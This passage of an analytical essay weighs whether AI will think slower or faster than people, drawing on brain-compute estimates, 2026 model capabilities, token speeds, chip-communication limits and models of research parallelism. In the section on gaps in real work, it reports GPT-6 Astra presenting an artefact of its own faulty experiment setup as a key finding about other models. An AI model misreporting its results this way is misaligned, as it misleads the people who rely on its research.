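To see how much the choice of level matters, take one machine and keep it fixed. Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that simulated a mouse's cortex, does about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Its speed relative to a brain is

speed = FLOP/s the machine can do ÷ FLOP/s the job needs

| What Fugaku has to do | FLOP/s needed | Speed relative to a brain |
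|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith, low end) | 10<sup>13</sup> | 40,000 times faster |
| Match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith, central figure) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 400 times faster |
| Simulate groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 400 times faster |
| Match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith, high end) | 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 times faster |
| Simulate every neuron's spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.5 times slower |
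| Simulate currents along every branch | 10<sup>22</sup> | 25,000 times slower |
| Simulate the cells' chemistry | 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 million times slower |
| Simulate every molecule | 10<sup>43</sup> | 25 trillion trillion times slower |

On the same hardware, an hour's thinking could take 9 seconds with a model of groups of neurons, or nearly 3,000 years with one that includes the cells' chemistry. jpaulson's estimate of a 2,400-fold slowdown falls between these. It would be about right for Fugaku if the brain's work took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to be higher than that.

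Dividing a computer's operations per second by a brain's overestimates how fast the computer would run, because it ignores the time spent accessing memory and passing messages. With Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computation per connection, this method predicts that Digital Twin Brain should have run 2.5 times faster than real time. It ran 65 times slower than real time, which is about 160 times slower than predicted. Even if Fugaku fell short by the same factor, it would still run more than twice as fast as a brain, using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation.

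FLOP/s also measures throughput, which doesn't guarantee serial speed. Carlsmith set these problems aside by assuming that memory and communication would be adequate.

### Whether the brain's design is hard to beat

If the brain were already close to the best possible thinking machine, engineers would have little hope of finding a more efficient method. Jacob Cannell argued for this view of the brain in a LessWrong post called "Brain Efficiency". According to Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Cannell claimed that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, and that this is a fundamental physical limit. On that frontier, no design can improve one of these without worsening another. Gietelink Oldenziel called the claims radical.

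Much of the dispute is about energy. The blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) compares three opinions on how close neurons come to the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. Cannell thought they used about ten times the minimum, Yudkowsky thought they used about a million times, and Sandberg was unsure but saw much room to improve on nature.

Estimates can differ this much because people disagree about how much computation a neuron does. If a 20-watt brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, each one takes 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, or about 7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. That is close to Yudkowsky's figure. For the brain to use only ten times the minimum, each operation would have to be equivalent to some 700,000 bit erasures. An operation is certainly equivalent to more than one, since a synapse handles a signal of varying strength and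 sending the signal also takes energy, but it is much harder to say whether it is equivalent to hundreds of thousands.

Even if Cannell is right, that gives the sceptics little support. Cannell's argument would rule out a machine that beats the brain at everything on the same power supply. But a design on a Pareto frontier can still become faster by using more energy, and a data centre can draw far more than the brain's 20 watts.

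The blogger also gave a biological reason to think the brain's algorithms are good. Gorillas and orangutans spend eight or nine hours a day finding and eating food, which seems to be about as much as a primate can manage, and their brains are small for their bodies. Food has apparently limited the size of primate brains, so any change that got more intelligence out of the same number of neurons would have been a big advantage. On this view, humans run much the same general-purpose algorithms as other apes, but have a larger brain and a lot of knowledge inherited from other people. The blogger also thought machine-learning researchers were converging on algorithms about as efficient as the brain's.

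One of jpaulson's commenters pointed out the weakness in arguments like this. Evolution moves in small steps, so it can easily miss a much better algorithm that isn't a small change away from the existing one. It also never selected for skill at physics or programming. An ape's brain may be close to optimal for seeing and climbing, which apes have done for millions of years, but leave plenty of room for improvement in work that people took up very recently.

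### Learning from little data

A more promising argument for brain-like AI is that people learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 150 million by age 20, while developers train large language models on trillions. A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* made this point with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that couldn't add reliably even though its training data included plenty of arithmetic. The commenter thought researchers had tried most of the small changes to this kind of model, and that a big improvement in learning might need a fundamentally different approach.

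Training also takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. A brain learns on the same hardware it thinks with. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it would do about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in its first 20 years, which is far less than developers now use to train a leading language model.

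People also keep learning after their education ends. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers the corrections and is much more useful after six months. A language model's connection strengths usually stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or the text of the current conversation.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is a prominent supporter of the view that human-level AI will need to learn more like the brain does. He doesn't expect larger language models to reach human level. By "brain-like" he means an AI that uses similar learning algorithms, and he doesn't think building one requires copying a brain neuron by neuron. If he is right, developers still need to make an important discovery, but the resulting AI needn't run at the speed of a brain simulation. Copying neurons also wouldn't automatically provide this kind of learning, since neither Digital Twin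 Brain nor CerebroSim can learn.

### What AI does without simulating neurons

Language models use artificial neural networks, which borrow a general idea from the brain. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable connection strengths, adds them up and puts the total through a simple function. But the units don't fire spikes, and the computer doesn't have to simulate voltages over thousands of tiny time steps. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took about 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. A computer with Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could do enough arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 of these passes a second.

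Such methods have produced more than narrow skills since 2014, when jpaulson could reasonably say they had not. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has also chosen experiments in AI research more efficiently than the human experts recruited to compete with it.

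OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. That result is some evidence against the idea that only a brain-like system can learn something new from a little experience, although a small game is much simpler to learn than a job.

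In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He thought that simple errors were no longer the main problem, but that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### What it still can't do

To look for those gaps, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models work from the staff of the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of employees. None met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying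 the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own poor setup had caused it. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

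That last weakness fits Byrnes's view quite well, since a good employee would learn the house style from a few examples and corrections. But the gaps are also closing without brain-like methods. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step. When the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, was released, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, a large improvement that still leaves more than four fifths of the projects short of that standard.

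Models also fall short of replacing people in AI research, the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this work.

So jpaulson's first premise is false for much intellectual work, including some that few people can do. It could still be true of judgement or learning on the job, because no machine yet matches a capable person at either. But even if AI needed brain-like learning, that need would make the AI slow only if the missing abilities depended on details inside neurons that no method using less computation could replace. So far, nobody has found an intellectual task that depends on such details.

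## How fast today's AI models run

The AI systems that now do research-level mathematics and parts of office jobs are language models. In late 2026, the best ones write about 50 to 750 tokens a second, depending on the hardware and the price. Even at 50 tokens a second, they write about 20 times as fast as a good typist. Their advantage is much smaller on whole tasks, because they write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer and often have to wait for other programs.

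### Why a language model writes one token at a time

In each forward pass, a language model takes all the text so far and computes how likely each possible next token is. The program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the next pass can't start until that token is added. Reading a prompt is much faster than generating text, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start and the network can process them at once.

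*How fast can an LLM go?* calculates the difference between reading and writing speed for a version of Llama 3 with about 70 billion weights, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. At best, two Nvidia H100 chips can read a 1,024-token prompt in 37 milliseconds but need 13 seconds to write a reply of the same length.

The chips spend most of the 13 seconds reading numbers from memory. For every new token, they have to read all 69 gigabytes of weights, plus 16 gigabytes of stored results from earlier in the conversations. Together they can read 6,700 gigabytes a second, so this takes about 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 2 milliseconds, and the chips can do it while they read.

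The example has 64 conversations running at once. Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for all of them, so each conversation gets 78 tokens a second and the total is about 5,000. A single conversation with both chips to itself would get only about 96. Sharing the chips multiplies throughput by about 50 and slows each conversation by only a fifth. (These are theoretical limits, and most real systems reach 20 to 50% of them.)

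The world's total output can therefore be very large even though each conversation runs at a modest speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the AI chips in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a large model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6.

A pass also has to go through the layers in order. Large models don't fit on one chip, so several chips share the work and have to exchange partial results several times per layer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) says the delay in these exchanges matters more than how much data the links can carry.

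### Twenty milliseconds per token

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Erdil estimated that a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second. He assumed a model with about 100 layers and two large matrix multiplications in each.

This fitted the services of the time quite well. A commenter on *What will GPT 2030 look like* reported measurements for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The model wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute (50 a second) shortly after its release, and later only about 1,200 a minute (20 a second).

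Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, or 20 milliseconds per token, is roughly the speed at which a company uses its hardware cost-effectively, not a physical limit. Erdil counted multiplications big enough to keep an A100 chip busy. Two hundred of the smallest possible multiplications would take only 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second, but the chip would be idle most of the time.

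Companies also had little reason to go faster. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual target for interactive services at one token every 50 to 100 milliseconds, or 10 to 20 a second. Few people can read faster than that. Reading speed stopped being a sensible target once models began to reason at length before answering and to work for hours without anyone reading along.

### Buying speed with idle hardware

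Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in 2022 that a model's owner can make it run *k*<sup>2</sup> times faster by using each chip *k* times less efficiently.

To see why, imagine cutting each matrix into square blocks and giving one block to each chip. If a block is *m* numbers wide and the chip handles *b* conversations at once, then for each multiplication

arithmetic per chip = 2 × *m* × *m* × *b* operations

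data read and written per chip = 2 × *m* × *m* + 4 × *m* × *b* bytes

If *m* and *b* both shrink by a factor of *k*, the amount of arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*<sup>3</sup>, because it is proportional to a product of three factors that each shrink. Each part of the data depends on only two, so the amount of data falls by a factor of *k*<sup>2</sup>. If the chip was fully used before the change, it spent equal time on arithmetic and on moving data. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, but still only 1/*k*<sup>2</sup> as long as before, so the multiplication is *k*<sup>2</sup> times faster. The chip's arithmetic units are busy for only 1/*k* of that time, so each chip produces 1/*k* as many tokens per second as before.

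With *k* = 2, the blocks are a quarter of the size, so the model needs four times as many chips. Together they serve half as many conversations, each at four times the speed. Total output doubles, so each chip produces half as much as before.

Steinhardt also forecast how fast future models would be when their owners used the hardware efficiently. The median guess was 5 times human speed, though anything from half to 20 times human speed would have been no surprise. Accepting a fivefold loss of throughput would then make the model another 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed. Steinhardt's 2023 *What will GPT 2030 look like* applies the same figures to a model of 2030 and measures speed in words processed per minute. Even the slow end of the range is far from jpaulson's factor of 2,400.

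### How network delays end the bargain

The *k*<sup>2</sup> rule can't go on for ever, because messages between chips take time however small they are. Steinhardt knew this but left it out of the derivation, expecting it to matter only at high speeds. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, put it in and found that it matters early. In the simplest version of the model,

time per token = *L* × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*N* × *B*)

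The second part is the time to read the weights. *W* is their total size, *N* is the number of chips, and *B* is how fast each chip reads its memory. Doubling the number of chips halves this part.

The first part is the time for the exchanges. *L* is the number of layers, and each layer has four multiplications in sequence, with an exchange after each. The chips form a square grid, and each exchange runs along a line of √*N* chips. The messages pass along the line twice, at about a microsecond per hop, so this part grows with the number of chips.

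For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, *L* is 80. At 16 bits per weight *W* is 140 gigabytes, and an H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second. The formula then gives:

| Number of H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

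The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and each chip beyond that slows it down. It is only 2.6 times faster on 26 chips than on 4, so a further 25-fold speedup isn't possible on this hardware.

Larger models have lower speed limits. Erdil calculated a maximum of 966 tokens a second for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, 148 for GPT-3, and 56 for GPT-4, based on a leaked description of GPT-4's design. As a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of a model's size and rises with the cube root of memory speed, so a model four times larger runs half as fast, and doubling a model's speed requires memory that is eight times faster.

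Measurements support the pessimistic version. Steinhardt estimated that A100s could run Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, at about 0.7 milliseconds per token. Erdil cites Google's best result from the same year for a 62-billion-weight model, which was 13 milliseconds per token on Google's own chips, nearly 20 times slower. In 2024, the fastest service using Nvidia chips ran the larger Llama 3 at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the formula's limit.

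Even the formula is a little optimistic, because it ignores the fixed time needed to start each exchange. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Inference economics of language models*, one of Nvidia's standard methods takes 30 microseconds to combine results across eight chips, even if the result is a single byte. Llama 3's 320 exchanges would then take 9.6 milliseconds per token, limiting it to about 100 tokens a second. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found a similar problem on single chips running small models. On an H100, the speedup was only about a third of what memory speed alone would predict, because an ordinary processor took time to launch each small piece of work. The same kind of launch delay limits brain simulations on GPUs.

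### Speeds in late 2026

The strongest models are bigger than Llama 3, but they now run faster than GPT-4 did in 2023. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* measured Anthropic's best general-purpose model at 103 tokens a second in November 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers who pay double can use a Fast mode that is up to 2.5 times faster, which would be up to about 260 tokens a second.

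OpenAI sells a bigger speedup. In August 2026, *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, that writes up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which must therefore be about 54 tokens a second. Ultrafast runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor out of a whole silicon wafer.

Smaller models run even faster on such hardware. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports that a 70-billion-weight Llama runs at 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Groq, which also designs chips for running language models, gets up to 3,431 tokens a second from Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. Both models are far less capable than Fable 5.2 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

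| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, late 2023 | 20 to 50 | 15 to 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 103 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Fast mode | up to about 260 | 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras | 2,100 to 2,500 | 1,600 to 1,900 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 2,600 |

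Cerebras gets its speed by storing a model's weights on the same chip that processes them. An ordinary GPU keeps most of the weights in separate memory chips and has to fetch them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that even the best GPUs can't give one user more than a few tens of tokens a second from a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that each Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the weights never have to leave the wafer. A model of that size would need four wafers, and each token passes through them in turn.

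GPUs have been catching up, though. On 1 October, OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It runs up to 8 times faster than the standard version on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Part of the gain came from OpenAI's engineers using its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips.

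### How engineers make a model faster

Speculative decoding, a common method, lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. As *ProfInfer* (2026) describes it, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Because the drafted tokens are already there, the large model can check them all in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own.

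Suppose a pass of the large model takes 20 milliseconds and the small one drafts four tokens in 8 milliseconds. If the large model accepts two of them on average and adds one of its own, it produces three tokens in 28 milliseconds, or 107 a second instead of 50. Epoch AI says the method can double a large model's speed with no extra cost or loss of quality. It works best on predictable text, because the large model accepts more of the small model's tokens.

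Storing each weight less precisely also helps, because the chips have less to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the limit on speed fourfold. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that is about as much as Nvidia's memory improved over two generations of chips.

Many recent models also have separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A chip serving one conversation therefore reads far fewer weights per token. When it serves hundreds at once, different conversations use different experts, so the chip still reads nearly all of them.

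A designer can also shorten the chain of steps. In the usual design, each layer first gathers information from the earlier text and then processes it. Google's PaLM did both at once, which Erdil says can halve the number of exchanges per layer. Using fewer layers would also help, but it usually makes a model's answers worse.

### Words per second in human terms

English speakers usually talk at two or three words a second, and a good typist manages two. Steinhardt assumed that people read four words a second. Fable 5.2's 77 words a second is about 20 times as fast as reading, 30 times as fast as talking and nearly 40 times as fast as typing.

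GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writes about 140 times as fast as that reader reads. By this measure, it has already passed the 125 times human speed that Steinhardt thought possible for a 2030 model, but it did so by using a different kind of chip rather than by spreading the work over more GPUs.

But typing speed rarely limits how fast a person works, while a language model does much of its thinking by writing out long reasoning that the user usually doesn't see.

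Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting and found that it took 232 seconds to begin its answer. At 103 tokens a second, that is enough time to write about 24,000 tokens, or 18,000 words. A 300-word answer would take another 4 seconds, so the user would receive about 1.3 words a second over the whole wait, which is slower than a good typist.

The typist would also have needed time to think. Four minutes would be fast for a person solving a hard physics problem, but slow for one naming the capital of France. The model is also unusually slow at its highest effort setting, where it ranked 72nd out of 73 models for speed and wrote nearly four times as many tokens as the median model on the same set of tests.

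### Waiting for other programs

Besides writing text, models that work as agents run code, search the web and open files, and faster chips don't speed up those steps. Er describes a test by Cerebras on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from ordinary professional jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast can write up to 14 times as fast as the standard version, but it finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast.

If writing really was 14 times faster throughout, it must have taken up about 88% of the original time. In a task that used to take an hour, the model would have written for 53 minutes and waited for 7. Ultrafast cuts the writing to just under 4 minutes and leaves the waiting alone, so the task takes almost 11. Even a model that wrote instantly would need the 7 minutes. (Fourteen is a maximum, so the real share of waiting was probably smaller.)

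Cerebras also timed two models on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast was 7 times as fast, although it wrote 11 times as many tokens a second. Cerebras sells the chips and ran the tests itself, but it still measured a smaller speedup than its headline figure for tokens.

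### People and AI on the same task

At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. That could be very fast or rather slow, depending on how long a human expert would need for the same tasks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) reports a comparison in which human experts and AI systems had the same time limits on the same AI research tasks. The AI systems beat the experts on some of the tasks when both had two hours, but the experts did better with more time.

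The AI of 2025 was fast enough for research. It was ahead of people early on, when speed matters most, and fell behind because it made less use of the extra hours. An agent can write and test a lot of code in two hours, while a person may need much of that time just to understand the problem. Models have improved a lot since, so they can probably keep their lead for longer now, but in Epoch AI's recent tests they still tended to stick with their first attempt.

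The comparison also shows why it is hard to give AI a single speed. At two hours the AI had a better result than the experts, so in that sense it was faster. But it hadn't reached the results that took people much longer, so it has no speed to compare with theirs on those.

### Whether the best models will stay near human pace

One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that whenever AI can do a task, it does it "far far faster" than people. Erdil replied that this lumps together very different advantages. A computer multiplies numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but a language model producing 50 tokens a second wrote only about 20 times faster than a quick typist. The advantage has been smaller for harder and more general work.

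That could continue if customers keep choosing quality over speed. In another online discussion, a participant pointed out that people mostly preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, although it was slower. The participant argued that as AI takes on harder problems, people will accept long delays to get better decisions. On this view, AI that runs a company might end up running within a factor of 10 or 100 of human speed, and might even be slower than a person for the most important decisions.

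The reply was that this can't hold if AI transforms the economy. If the economy doubled every few weeks, somebody would have to design factories and machines very quickly, and AI at human speed couldn't keep up. This argument won't persuade sceptics, because it assumes the explosion they doubt. Another prediction in the reply, which is easier to check, was that for many uses people would prefer speed to quality, including speeds far beyond human ones.

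So far, customers want both quality and speed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it not noticeably better than the smaller Opus 5.5 for most others. Fable 5.2 also ranked first of 74 models in intelligence and next to last in speed on Artificial Analysis, as one would expect from the argument for quality. But Mowshowitz also calls the Fast mode "a remarkably good deal". It runs the same model faster at a higher price, so the customer loses no quality. OpenAI offers the same trade with its Ultrafast modes.

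Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, thinks much higher speeds are possible. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights, running on Cerebras hardware, wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second. It lists ten ways to go faster. For example, programmers could design a language that needs far fewer tokens. Developers could train models to reason in fewer words, or to reason within a few forward passes without writing anything out. Engineers could build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits, and run the chip at a higher clock speed in a bath of coolant.

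With all ten together, Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the task took about 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster than in the demonstration. Nobody has built such a system, and the combined speedup may be smaller than multiplying the gains suggests. Making a model work in fewer steps usually lowers its quality somewhat, and a chip with fixed weights is out of date as soon as a better model appears. To make up for the lost quality, Gwern suggests running ten fast copies and having another pick the best result. That works well for programs, because a computer can test them, but less well for work that is hard to judge.

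Gwern also doubts that anyone would need a complicated program in 10 milliseconds. The owner of such a fast machine would more likely let the model think for longer. Developers have already done something like this. The best models write at least twice as many tokens a second as GPT-4 did in late 2023, but they write so much reasoning that a hard question can take minutes. If that continues, faster chips will mostly give people better answers after the same wait.

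## How thinking speed turns into research progress

jpaulson's last premise is that an AI that thinks more slowly than a person can't improve AI faster than human researchers do. That holds for a single slow mind, but a large group of them could do it, depending on how well research divides among them and how much hardware each one needs. Thinking quickly also speeds up research less than you might expect, because a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. Today's AI systems write far faster than people, and measurements of their research mostly assess their skill or how much they help their users.

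### How many slow minds equal one person

Suppose *N* copies of an AI work together, each thinking at speed *s*, where a person's speed is 1. In a simple model,

research per day = *s* × *N*<sup>*p*</sup>

The power *p* describes how well the work divides. If *p* is 1, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much as one. If *p* is 0.5, they do only about 32 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work, some wait for each other's results, and all spend time explaining what they have found. A single mind that thinks a thousand times faster has none of these problems, so it does a thousand times as much whatever *p* is.

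The copies match one person when *s* × *N*<sup>*p*</sup> equals 1. The table gives the number of copies needed at three speeds, assuming each copy is as skilled as the person.

| Speed of each copy | Copies needed at *p* = 1 | At *p* = 0.75 | At *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times slower than a person | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 65 times slower | 65 | about 260 | about 4,200 |
| 2,400 times slower | 2,400 | about 32,000 | about 5.8 million |

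Human teams also lose time by working in parallel, so matching a team of a hundred people takes only a hundred times the number in the table.

Whether anyone could run that many copies depends on how much hardware each one needs. Digital Twin Brain, the simulation that ran 65 times slower than life, used 14,012 GPUs. If a simulation like that could do research, matching one person would take about 910,000 GPUs at *p* = 1 and 59 million at *p* = 0.5. A program that thought just as slowly but ran on a single GPU would need 65 GPUs at *p* = 1 and about 4,200 at *p* = 0.5, which a company could rent. So the premise is close to the truth for a brain simulation that needs thousands of GPUs per copy, but wrong for an equally slow program that needs only one.

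### How well research divides

Nobody knows what *p* is for AI research. Yudkowsky suspects that it is low for human science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he thinks real progress has continued at a roughly constant rate, and that an extra decade is worth much more to a field than extra people. He also points out that Intel hasn't hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because the most valuable discoveries build on ones that its researchers haven't made yet. (He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance.)

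One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, which chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

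Copies of an AI might work together better than people do. They could pass on a skill by copying it, whereas each person has to learn it over several years. *p* could be higher for AI if human science scales badly because of slow communication, long training and office politics, as Yudkowsky thinks most likely. But AI will have the same trouble if science scales badly because each discovery depends on the last. Copies of one model may also share habits and blind spots, so many of them could pursue the same bad idea.

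A low *p* makes speed worth paying for. Customers who pay double for each token can run Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster. At that top speed, a fixed budget covers half as many tokens and a fifth as many copies. If *p* = 1, this halves the research they get for their money. If *p* = 0.5, they get about 12% more, because less is lost to working in parallel when there are fewer copies.

### Waiting for experiments

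So far, the model has treated research as nothing but thinking. Researchers also wait for experiments, which don't finish any sooner because the person waiting thinks quickly. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about programs that can only partly run in parallel, and his reasoning is now called Amdahl's law. If a share *w* of a project consists of experiments that run at a fixed pace, then

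time taken, relative to a person = *w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*

Take a project that takes a person 100 days.

| Thinking speed | If 50 of the days are experiments | If 90 of the days are experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 times slower | 329 years | 66 years |
| 65 times slower | 3,300 days | 740 days |
| 5 times slower | 300 days | 140 days |
| Human speed | 100 days | 100 days |
| 10 times faster | 55 days | 91 days |
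| 1,000 times faster | 50 days | 90 days |

If experiments take up half of a project's time, a researcher who thinks ten times faster finishes only 1.8 times as fast, while one who thinks 65 times slower takes 33 times as long. Slower thinking lengthens a project much more than faster thinking shortens it, because the experiments set a minimum length but no maximum. The slowdown is smaller when the project is mostly waiting. If experiments take up 90 days of a 100-day project, thinking 65 times slower makes the project only 7.4 times as long.

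Extra copies, like extra speed, shorten only the thinking part. At *p* = 0.5, about 4,200 copies would cut the slow AI's time from 3,300 days to 100, but no number of copies could reduce it below 50 days.

A fast thinker can also work on other projects while it waits for an experiment to finish. With enough equipment, it could keep ten unrelated projects going at once. Its total output could then be nearly ten times a person's, even though each result arrived only 1.8 times sooner. Working in parallel doesn't help when each project builds on the results of the previous one.

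How much time researchers spend waiting depends on the field. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether laboratories close at night. Most do, so equipment can't be what limits them, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. He says that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would only make them more frustrated about telescope time. Mathematicians, at the other extreme, can usually work without any equipment. AI has had some of its most striking research successes in mathematics, such as the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, although it also helps that computers can check proofs.

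The share of research time spent waiting may change. There is little reason to build much faster instruments while researchers think at human speed. Yudkowsky argues that if thinking became fast and cheap, people would invest in removing whatever was delaying research. But he concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so fast-thinking researchers could wait a long time for better instruments.

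### Thinking instead of experimenting

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same experiments however much thought goes into them. A researcher with plenty of time to think might work out in advance that some of them aren't worth running. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

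speed of research = (speed of researchers)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

Each factor is measured relative to its old level, so the second one is 1 if computing power stays the same. A thinker ten times faster would do research 3.5 times faster, about twice the speedup under Amdahl's law. A thinker 65 times slower would do research 10 times slower, compared with 33 times slower under Amdahl's law, and one 2,400 times slower would do it 72 times slower. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no limit on how much faster thinking can speed up research, and slow thinking reduces research speed by less.

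Kwa gives some evidence of how strict such bottlenecks are, though it concerns coding rather than experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added 8 times as much code per person per day to its programs as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase is impossible under those assumptions, so researchers must be changing the mix.

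That could mean they are using code in place of other work. Kwa assumes a formula like Greenblatt's, which gives coding half the weight, and gets a speedup of √8, or about 2.8 times, for a researcher's work overall. But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In an experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Researchers may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, some of them for fun. After allowing for this, Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree with his analysis.

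### A faster-thinking dog

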